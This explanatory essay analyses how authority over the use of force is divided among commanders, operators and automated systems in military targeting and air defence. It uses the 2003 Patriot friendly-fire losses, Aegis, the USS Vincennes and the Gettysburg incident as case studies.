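# Operational and tactical authority in military AI: who may decide what among commanders, operators and automated systems

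## Who may decide to use force: levels of war, command and delegation

Armed forces divide the power to use weapons among levels of command. A headquarters that runs a campaign decides what its forces may attack and on what terms, and the units in contact with the enemy decide on particular engagements within those terms. Each of these powers is a decision right, and almost everyone who holds one received it, with limits, from a superior. Software is now used at both levels. In headquarters it sorts intelligence and recommends targets, and in missile batteries, on warships and on some drones it can select a target and fire. A force that adopts such software has to determine which decision rights to give it, who may grant them, and how that person can limit and revoke them.

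Armed forces spread the decision to use force over many people and, for a planned air strike, over weeks or months. So in any given case it helps to ask who or what made each decision, what that person or system knew, and how much time there was. Most public argument about military AI and the use of force concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. That argument tends to focus on the last few seconds and on whether a person fires the weapon.

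### Levels of war

Military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate, distinguishes three levels of war. At the strategic level, governments and alliances decide a war's aims and limits. At the operational level, a commander plans and runs a campaign in a theatre. At the tactical level, units and crews fight particular engagements. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states' ambassadors sit, and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe work at the strategic level. A joint task force commander, with land, air and naval forces under one headquarters, runs the campaign. The component commands for air, land and other forces are below that headquarters, and *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine of November 2021, treats their work as tactical.

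The level of a decision depends on how much it settles (the purpose of a war, the course of a campaign, the fate of one building), not on the rank of the person who makes it. The head of an air component is usually a general who directs hundreds of aircraft, but in targeting this general makes the tactical decision of which aircraft will attack which target on a list that somebody else has approved. A major on the joint staff who drafts that list is doing operational-level work. The Council sometimes rules on a single target, which is a tactical decision, because the consequences may extend beyond the tactical level.

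### Four decisions behind one bomb

Dropping a single bomb involves at least four decisions, which people often treat as one: setting the rules of engagement, approving the target, authorising the engagement, and releasing the weapon.

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom forces may use force. For a NATO operation, the Council approves them, and the joint task force commander carries them out and may request changes. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules. Commanders lower down can add rules for a particular mission if these comply with their seniors' rules and the law of war. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for air and missile defence, gives the example of a rule that stops fighter pilots from shooting at an aircraft they cannot yet see, or at one across an international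 boundary. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of war but never looser. They also never remove American unit commanders' right and obligation to defend their units.

Target approval is the decision that forces may attack a given person, object or class of objects. In NATO, the Council first approves target sets, which are broad categories such as air defences or ballistic missiles. Staff at the joint task force then look for individual entities within those sets. A validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate, checks each one against the campaign's objectives, the law, the rules of engagement and the quality of the intelligence. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, but forces may not attack it until the commander ranks and approves a shorter list that includes it. NATO defines this shorter list, the joint prioritised target list, as "a formal order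 to component commands to engage targets".

Two further lists limit the first two. The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached, and the no-strike list holds places that law or policy protects, such as a working hospital. The task force must go back to the Council if it wants to strike a target outside the approved sets. The Supreme Allied Commander or the Council reviews each strike on a sensitive target. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can remove it. Each nation can veto the use of its own aircraft against a target, even if everybody else has agreed to it.

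Engagement authority is the power to order the immediate use of a weapon against a target. NATO planners list who holds it in an annex to the operation plan. Where the plan permits, a holder may delegate the authority down the chain of command after weighing the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage. Two targets on the same approved list can therefore need different people's consent. A subordinate commander might decide whether to strike an ammunition store in open desert, while the decision on an identical store beside a block of flats might go up to the joint task force or higher.

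Releasing the weapon is the last act, and it belongs to a crew. Even here the doctrine separates the person who acts from the person who answers for it. In close air support, where aircraft attack near friendly troops, the ground commander may delegate engagement authority to a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs the pilot by radio and clears the release. NATO adds in a footnote that the authority and responsibility for the ordnance stay with the ground commander. The controller gives the clearance, the pilot presses the switch, and the commander, who may see neither the aircraft nor the target, is responsible for the result. (American air defenders also speak of "weapons release authority", which is a much narrower thing: the power, originating with the President, to fire the interceptors that defend the United States itself against ballistic missiles.)

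### What a commander hands over and what stays

Delegation in NATO appears to duplicate responsibility for the use of force rather than transfer it. Commanders remain responsible for targeting regardless of what their staff and legal advisers tell them. A component command must ensure that every target it sends down has been validated and approved, but the officers who receive the target keep their own duties under the law and the rules of engagement. Those who carry out an attack should cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The commander also keeps the power to set limits on the delegated authority, change them during the operation and withdraw the authority.

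Command relationships determine who directs a unit. A commander with operational control can assign a unit missions and direct how it is used to carry them out. The American version is broad and includes reorganising the forces concerned. NATO's is narrower because member states lend their forces for stated purposes and keep full command of them. Tactical control is narrower still, covering only the local direction of movements and manoeuvres needed for a particular task. For example, an American naval component commander normally gives tactical control of ships that can shoot down missiles to the task force commander who has most of them. In air defence, tactical control of a ship does not by itself include authority to approve a shot at a given kind of target, because the joint force commander delegates that authority separately.

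How much a commander delegates depends partly on command philosophy, which in the US Army is mission command. The commander states the purpose of the operation and the intended result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, quote the Army's definition of an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The qualifier "appropriate to the situation" leaves the commander free to hold a decision back. NATO's targeting principles likewise call for control "as low as is reasonably possible". Neither principle delegates authority over the rules of engagement or the choice of target sets. Mission command also depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding among people, so a commander can't extend it to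 a machine just by giving the machine the same order.

### Time: deliberate and dynamic targeting

Doctrine divides targeting into two kinds according to how much time is available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff already know about and have prepared for. Aircraft attack them at a scheduled hour, or on call using a plan made in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for that process, usually within the current 24 hours. Crews and controllers then work through a shorter sequence, which NATO calls find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Somebody still has to validate the target and authorise the attack, but in less time. The two kinds overlap, because an on-call target gets deliberate planning and then usually dynamic execution.

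*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) follows the six phases of NATO's targeting cycle with the help of more than fifty practitioners, from intelligence officers and lawyers to commanders. Before anyone picks a target, analysts study how a whole enemy system works to learn which part is worth attacking. This can take many months and require outside experts for something like an oil refinery, where a badly chosen aim point could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently destroys the plant. NATO finds it politically awkward to do such work on countries with which it is at peace. Ekelhof warns that a force might therefore use up its prepared targets in the first days or weeks of a war and spend the rest of it reacting to whatever appears. A headquarters in that position would have good reason to want software that finds and prepares targets faster.

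NATO has a separate term, combat engagement, for action so immediate that neither deliberate nor dynamic targeting is feasible. NATO's targeting procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, and Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of the analysis for the same reason. Descriptions of the careful six-phase cycle therefore offer limited reassurance about weapons in general. The cycle does not cover the defence of ships and bases against incoming missiles, which is the purpose of many of the oldest automated weapons.

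### Air defence, where one decision can sit at five levels

Missiles leave little time for a decision, so American air defenders assign authority in advance and divide it into narrower powers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three. Identification authority is the power to label an unknown radar contact, for example as friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the power to prepare for an engagement by sending a fighter towards the contact or having a missile battery track it. Engagement authority is the power to have the contact shot down. Permission to commit never implies permission to engage, even when one unit holds both authorities. A joint force commander may let a sector headquarters commit fighters while keeping engagement authority at a higher level, so that a junior command does not accidentally widen a conflict.

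Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally gives it to an area air defence commander. From there it can pass to a regional commander, a sector commander, a battalion's fire direction centre or a single fire unit. How far down it goes depends on the type of target. In the doctrine's example, the smallest short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones on their own authority, and surface-to-air missile units may engage ballistic missiles, but authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays at sector level or above. This is presumably because a ballistic missile gives almost no time to decide and has nobody aboard, while an aircraft usually gives more time and might turn out to be friendly or an airliner.

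The area air defence commander must also choose the mode of control for surface-based missile units. Under centralised control, a fire unit must ask a higher echelon for permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, the unit engages without asking, and the higher echelon monitors and steps in only by exception, for instance to stop two batteries from firing at the same target or one of them from firing at a friendly aircraft. A unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters conducts what the doctrine calls "autonomous operations". Its commander takes full responsibility and continues under the last rules and orders received. "Autonomous" here refers to people cut off from their headquarters, not to machines.

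The other choice is the weapons control status, an order that sets how readily units may fire:

| Status | When a unit may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | At any aircraft or missile it has not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only at those it has identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a specific order |

Weapons control status determines whether crews may fire on an unidentified aircraft, which is allowed under "free" but not under "tight" until somebody labels the aircraft hostile. According to the U.S. Air Force, control status is one of three battle management tools, along with air defence warning conditions and fire control orders, that the area air defence commander can delegate down to the tactical level. By changing the status, a commander changes what every crew under the order may do, even in engagements the commander will never see. A lieutenant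 looking at a screen then decides about the particular aircraft.

### A planned strike, step by step

Air strikes show more clearly how little of the decision to use force may be left to the person at the weapon. Ekelhof works through an example in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which does not treat posts there as its own policy. An F-16 pilot on a deliberate mission has orders to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. The night is overcast, with heavy rain.

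Before take-off the pilot receives a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points the bombs should hit, the recommended number and type of weapons, the weather forecast, and an estimate of collateral damage. The estimate is low provided everyone follows the precautions already worked out. The pilot loads the coordinates into the aircraft, along with the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should arrive, and flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. "Finding" the target is a matter of navigation, and "tracking" a compound is easy. The pilot would normally confirm the target with the sensors, but they are of little help in this weather, so the pilot relies on the aircraft, the guidance system and the checks done at headquarters. The aircraft's computer suggests the best moment to release, and the pilot presses the switch, which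 aircrew call "pickling". Afterwards the crew can often report little more than that the bomb hit.

For a NATO mission the decisions fall out like this:

| Decision | Holder | Level | Left for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement and target sets | North Atlantic Council | Strategic | To obey them |
| Approving the compound as a target | Joint force commander, after work by intelligence staff and lawyers | Operational | Nothing |
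| Assigning the target and matching a weapon to it | Joint force commander, on the staff's recommendation | Operational | Nothing |
| Detailed mission planning | Air component and unit planners | Tactical | Last-minute preparation; loading the data |
| Authorising the engagement | A high or low echelon, depending on the collateral damage expected | Operational or tactical | Possibly discretion to strike without a further call |
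| Releasing the bomb | Pilot, at a moment the computer suggests | Tactical | To press the switch or not |

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or carry out a legal analysis during the flight. The pilot can still choose not to press the switch, and NATO's duty to cancel an attack that has gone wrong applies to the pilot as much as to anyone. But that duty begins when something "becomes apparent", and very little will become apparent through cloud at night. If a family moved into the compound that evening, the pilot would be the last person able to stop the bomb but among the least likely to know they were there. The strike depends on information held at the operational level, which may be hours old or more when the pilot releases the bomb.

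Not all NATO allies think a target must always be identified again when an attack is carried out. In a reservation to the previous edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy maintained that positive identification during the execution phase is always necessary only in dynamic targeting. On that reading, the headquarters' earlier identification of a planned target can be enough.

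The rainy-night example does not represent all air strikes. Ekelhof chose a fixed target, a satellite-guided bomb and weather that blinds the sensors, each of which reduces the pilot's role. The account of what happens in the cockpit rests mostly on interviews because little about it is public. Dynamic missions differ, but they do not always give the pilot more information. The pilot may start with only an area to patrol and a time slot, then receive by radio only what the attack requires, sometimes without learning what kind of target it is.

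Many participants in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons want to preserve "meaningful human control", and they assume that a pilot in a cockpit has it. Article 36, a British campaign group, has argued that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not count as human control in any substantive sense. The F-16 pilot might fail that test, even though the mission involves no autonomous weapon. One can reply that the pilot acts on a known target, expects a known effect, and has good reason to trust the people who prepared the mission. Ekelhof thinks the dispute should not start from the pilot, because many people exercise control over such a mission at different stages, and that one should ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. That seems right as a description, but the ICRC post does not go on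 to claim that control at the planning stage is enough. An organisation can spread control so thinly that everyone relies on a check that somebody else was supposed to make.

### Where software takes part

An automated function can enter these separate decisions in three ways: it can recommend, filter what people see, or act within limits.

Recommendation is the most familiar role for automated systems, and it long predates the current wave of AI. Planners use software to work out which weapon will do the required damage to a target, and another program to estimate the harm to civilians. The F-16's computer recommends when to release a weapon. In air defence, battle management aids suggest which battery should engage which incoming missile. In each case a person keeps the right to decide. Whether they exercise it depends on how much time they have, what else they can check, and automation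 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that automated systems "are not infallible" and tell operators to keep their own judgement. This advice is sound, but it is hard to follow when the software is used because there is no time to decide without it.

Filtering information gets less attention and may matter more. Ekelhof reports that intelligence staff arguably do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. They sort information, deciding which of a million images anyone will look at. Matei and Reed propose that AI do this sorting for every level of command. Field units would send up masses of raw data, and software would condense it into structured form, then distil it further. A brigade's intelligence officer would see one alert about a halted armoured column, while analysts at headquarters would study the wider pattern. Their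 argument is reasonable, since research they cite finds that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse. They also acknowledge the danger that senior commanders who see everything will be unable to resist directing every squad.

This work proposes a framework without testing it, and it leaves a gap on authority. Nobody treats filtering as a decision right, and no annex to the operation plan names who holds authority over it or limits how that authority may be delegated. Yet filtering changes what an officer can decide in practice, even though the officer's formal power stays the same. An officer choosing among ten targets on a screen cannot choose an eleventh that the software ranked too low to show, or weigh a report of a nearby school that the software filtered out as irrelevant.

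Some air defence systems, including those on Aegis warships and in Patriot batteries, can label a radar contact as friendly or hostile without human help. This saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff list friendly fire, attacks on civilians and mistaken protection of an enemy among the risks. Under the control status "weapons tight", crews may fire only at contacts identified as hostile, so a machine that assigns that label makes much of the decision to engage, even if a person still gives the order.

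Most people who talk about autonomous weapons have in mind systems that act within limits. Ekelhof lists the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome among systems that can by themselves search for a threat, evaluate it, track it, engage it and assess the result. A simpler example is the equipment that releases flares and chaff to protect an aircraft from missiles. It responds to a threat at once, and the crew's only part is to flick a "consent" switch at the start of the mission. The crew thereby delegates the decision in advance, for a class of events rather than a particular one, without knowing what will set the system off. Putting an air-defence battery in automatic mode delegates the decision in the same way, but a mistake there can kill somebody.

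### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control refer to a loop, the cycle of detecting a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. A human is in the loop if the system cannot engage a target until a person approves that engagement. A human is on the loop if the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system, once activated, engages with no person able to approve or stop the engagement.

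These labels distinguish weapons that wait for a person to act from weapons that do not. But they describe only how a machine relates to its supervisor, and leave out where that person stands in the chain of command, which of the four decisions is at issue, and what the person can see. The F-16 pilot is in the loop by the strictest standard, since nothing falls until the pilot presses a switch, but has no part in choosing the target. The crew of a missile battery in automatic mode is on the loop, but a distant headquarters may have set the control status and decided which kinds of target the crew may engage. One system can also carry several labels at once. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff write "no man in the loop", they mean automatic identification, and a person may still have to authorise the shot.

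The terms "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" do not specify which human has authority. Air defence has three similar modes of control between a higher headquarters and a human fire unit. Under centralised control, the headquarters is in the loop and must approve each engagement. Under decentralised control, it is on the loop and can stop an engagement. When communications are lost, it is out of the loop. An air defender who says "centralised" must also name the echelon, because otherwise the crew would not know whom to ask. "Human on the loop" could refer to a lieutenant at the console, who can see the radar track but not the rest of the battle, or to an area commander, who can change the rules for every battery in the theatre and may never see the track.

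## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. In both cases the battery crew mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. The rules allowed a battery to fire at some missiles without asking a higher headquarters, because there might be no time to ask. This exception worked against the missiles it was meant for, but it also meant that a wrong label on a radar screen could lead a battery to fire at an aircraft, which its commanders had never authorised.

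### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. A battalion directs several batteries from a command post called the Information Coordination Central. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the software tries to identify the object's type and whose it is. The type matters because a battery responds differently to an aircraft, a ballistic missile and an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. To establish whose the object is, the crew or the software uses the track's location, speed and electronic emissions, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). They also check whether it answers Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically.

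The engagement mode determines whether an operator or the software initiates a launch. In semi-automatic mode the software identifies and ranks threatening tracks, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode the software fires at any track that meets set parameters unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran the battle once a person authorized it, which was reasonable for a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where software is much more likely to misidentify objects. Its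 automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence the software.

For these reasons, the Army's guidance in the 1980s was not to use the automatic mode. But in the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was confident in the result afterward, and its official guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues.

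### What a battery could fire at on its own

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Its full report is classified, but according to the published summary, the batteries' task was to defend against ballistic missiles. They also had a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles, but no assigned role against aircraft.

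Authority to engage aircraft was held above the battery level. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. But a battery facing a missile could act under its own rules, and it kept the right to self-defence even under "weapons hold".

This division between aircraft and missiles depends on correct classification. The battery had to classify a track before anyone could tell which rule applied, and the software did most of the classifying.

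The Patriot batteries operated among almost entirely friendly air traffic. Over 30 days they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even very accurate software can produce a worrying number of false alarms. If, for illustration, the software mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms in the month, nearly as many as there were real missiles. The actual exposure was greater, because there were about 60 batteries and several could track the same aircraft.

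### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. local time, it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Royal Air Force held a board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and US personnel. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

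The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared marking an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The track did not respond to their identification friend or foe (IFF) query. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire at one in self-defence, so they launched.

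The symbol depended on criteria programmed into Patriot's computer well before that night. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and the Tornado fitted them as it descended towards its base. The lack of an IFF reply also counted towards the classification, presumably because a missile has no transponder. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The people who wrote the criteria, and those who left them unchanged for Iraq, had more influence over what happened to the Tornado than anyone at the air operations centre that night.

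An IFF reply could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked its encrypted signal, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. A complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too, but the board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

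The board also thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a wider view of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had the voice and data links theirs lacked. They therefore continued under their existing rules, following the doctrine for isolated units.

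Holding fire might have prevented the shootdown, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and crews who believe a missile is coming at them have an obvious reason not to wait.

American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", in line with their procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that officials blamed the misidentification on the failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes. Five of the eight contributory factors it named concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of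 engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures.

The British explanation is more convincing because a self-defence rule that depends on every friendly transponder working is unsafe in a month with 41,000 sorties. Transponders fail, and the Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. Still, blaming the machine alone would be too simple. A person launched this missile after checking for a reply, and according to the British board, a Mode 4 response would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The crew had the formal power to decide, but all their information either came from the software or agreed with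 it.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The software could still select a track to engage, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This looked like a sensible compromise because it kept the speed of automatic mode and required a person to act before the system could fire.

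On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the Information Coordination Central, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and decided that it and the unit it was defending were the target. US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation. According to the summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports had made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile.

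The tactical director at the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant for the batteries to prepare to engage. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

The standby arrangement unintentionally removed the doctrinal separation between commit authority and engagement authority. Because only the launchers' standby status prevented an automatic engagement, an order to ready them would also make them fire. The tactical director had the authority to give that order, and gave it without knowing what it would do.

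The accounts of this incident conflict on important points. Central Command's summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley says that it ordered only readiness and the software launched them. The summary also says that operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, the radar showed a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, which was neither a missile nor the aircraft. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker to steer into its target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and it found the F/A-18 instead.

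Hawley later led the Army laboratory's study of the losses and spoke with the officer who had run the Army's inquiry, so his account is well informed. It is also a personal account by someone who had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992. The summary was short and, as The Washington Post noted, did not explain how operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile. Hawley's account does explain this. If he is right, the agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar radars running similar software can make the same mistake. A tactical director who hears two such reports might reasonably mistake them for independent evidence.

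The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, it said, there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the people at the console agreed with it

More attentive supervision might have caught most of the Patriot crews' errors in 2003. Training partly explains why the supervision failed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a July 2003 Army briefing, which said that the officers who control Patriot engagements had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Critics of the Army's air defence training also said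 that it emphasised rote drills over judgement.

The job itself is harder to fix, because people are bad at watching a machine that is almost always right and stepping in on the rare occasion when it is wrong. In an email about the two losses, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

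The choice between automatic and semi-automatic mode mattered less than one might expect. In semi-automatic mode, a person makes the final decision to engage, but with about as little information as a supervisor has in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a track that the system had misidentified.

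### Aegis and the captain's rules

The US Navy has a system that works in much the same way. Aegis, which equips its cruisers and destroyers, combines radars, computers and missiles, and can engage aircraft and missiles without a person's input. The two systems' functions line up closely:

| What the software does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine |
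| Picks out threats and leaves the firing to a person | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Fires at threats unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

On an Aegis ship, a "doctrine" is a computer rule that sets how the system handles tracks that meet stated conditions, such as a certain area, speed or course. The crew can switch on one doctrine or several at once. The captain approves them in advance and decides when to activate them, and so delegates a decision about a class of contacts before any of them has appeared.

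Using Patriot's automatic mode also means delegating decisions in advance, but an Aegis captain is better placed to do this. The captain sets the conditions for a particular stretch of sea, knows roughly what else is flying there, and is accountable for the result. The Patriot crew in Kuwait relied on criteria meant to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world. Even so, an Aegis doctrine is still a guess about aircraft that nobody has seen yet, so it is only as good as what the captain knows when activating it.

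The Army and Navy also staff and train differently. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. As evidence of the Navy's scepticism, they cite a 1991 training manual that warns sailors that IFF equipment may well malfunction and tells them to have friendly aircraft look at the contact.

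But according to the same passage of the manual, if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy's approach brings more people and more doubt into the process, but a sailor who followed that advice with the Tornado on the screen would have reached the same conclusion as the Patriot crew.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Here the software seems to have been right. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, which would have looked like an attack, and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

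The crew of the Vincennes was under great strain. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew expected an attack and interpreted an ambiguous situation as one. People on the ship made every decision, from identifying the track to firing the missiles, and the result was far deadlier than both Patriot losses combined.

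Kahn and colleagues treat this as bias against automation, which seems slightly inaccurate. By their own account, the crew "did not seem to recognize" what the system was showing them, and failing to notice information is different from distrusting it. This affects the remedy, because telling a crew to trust the computer more would not help them read it under fire.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, and its four case studies include the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses. It illustrates the argument with an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked incoming missiles less and less precisely when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not prioritize it because they assumed that no crew would leave the computer running that long.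 On this view, the gap between the people who write the software and those who use it can produce errors that look like the user's fault.

The two explanations of the Vincennes shootdown are compatible. A computer can have an aircraft's correct altitude and still display it in a way that a frightened crew will misread. Under either explanation, the shootdown is evidence against the idea that keeping every decision with people would have prevented losses like those of 2003. In all three cases, the people who could have stopped the engagement had misidentified the aircraft.

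### What changed, and how the systems run now

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew engagement authority from Patriot units, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. According to Hawley, this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before the controlling authority can answer a request to fire. Patriot units made no more launches, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles for them to stop. The Air Force still held authority over any Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

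Moving a decision up the chain of command, as the withdrawal did, protects aircraft because somebody with a wider view has to agree, but it may leave the troops under the missile undefended. That risk was serious because the batteries had a strong record against real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of their nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Hawley doesn't want to abolish the automatic mode. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each engagement, and a crew can trust software too little as well as too much.

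The Army tried to reduce the need for that choice by giving batteries better information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that the Army had added satellite radio at battalion level, with voice and data links to the higher headquarters that hold authority over identification and engagement. The Army also improved the software that classifies tracks. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and a protocol that gave operators more control.

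Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong. It added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, and trainees now learn how to query a classification and practise on incidents like those of 2003. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and crews still moved on before they were fully proficient. Similar errors continued in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. The formal requirement for "positive human control" did little to prevent this, because nobody had clearly defined it and officials could claim to meet it by having somebody at the console.

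Aegis and Patriot both remain in service with their automatic functions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists both among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. In practice a person may still make the decision, and may make it wrongly. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s from its own strike group in the Red Sea. One hit its target, and both crew members ejected and survived. The other missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had targeted a third aircraft but did not fire on it.

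Houthi forces in Yemen had recently launched drones and cruise missiles at the strike group, but several pieces of information should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that these aircraft were friendly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the inquiry called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". The inquiry found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it. According to Janes, the Navy listed among the causes a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors who would challenge a captain about to make a mistake.

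## Approval of air strikes in Mosul and Gaza

After the Patriot losses of 2003, the US Air Force moved engagement authority from the batteries to a higher level of command. In two later bombing campaigns, commanders instead let lower-ranking officers approve air strikes that endangered civilians. The US-led coalition against the Islamic State did this first in 2016 and then more widely during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. The Israeli military did it in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and its officers also had AI software that supplied them with targets.

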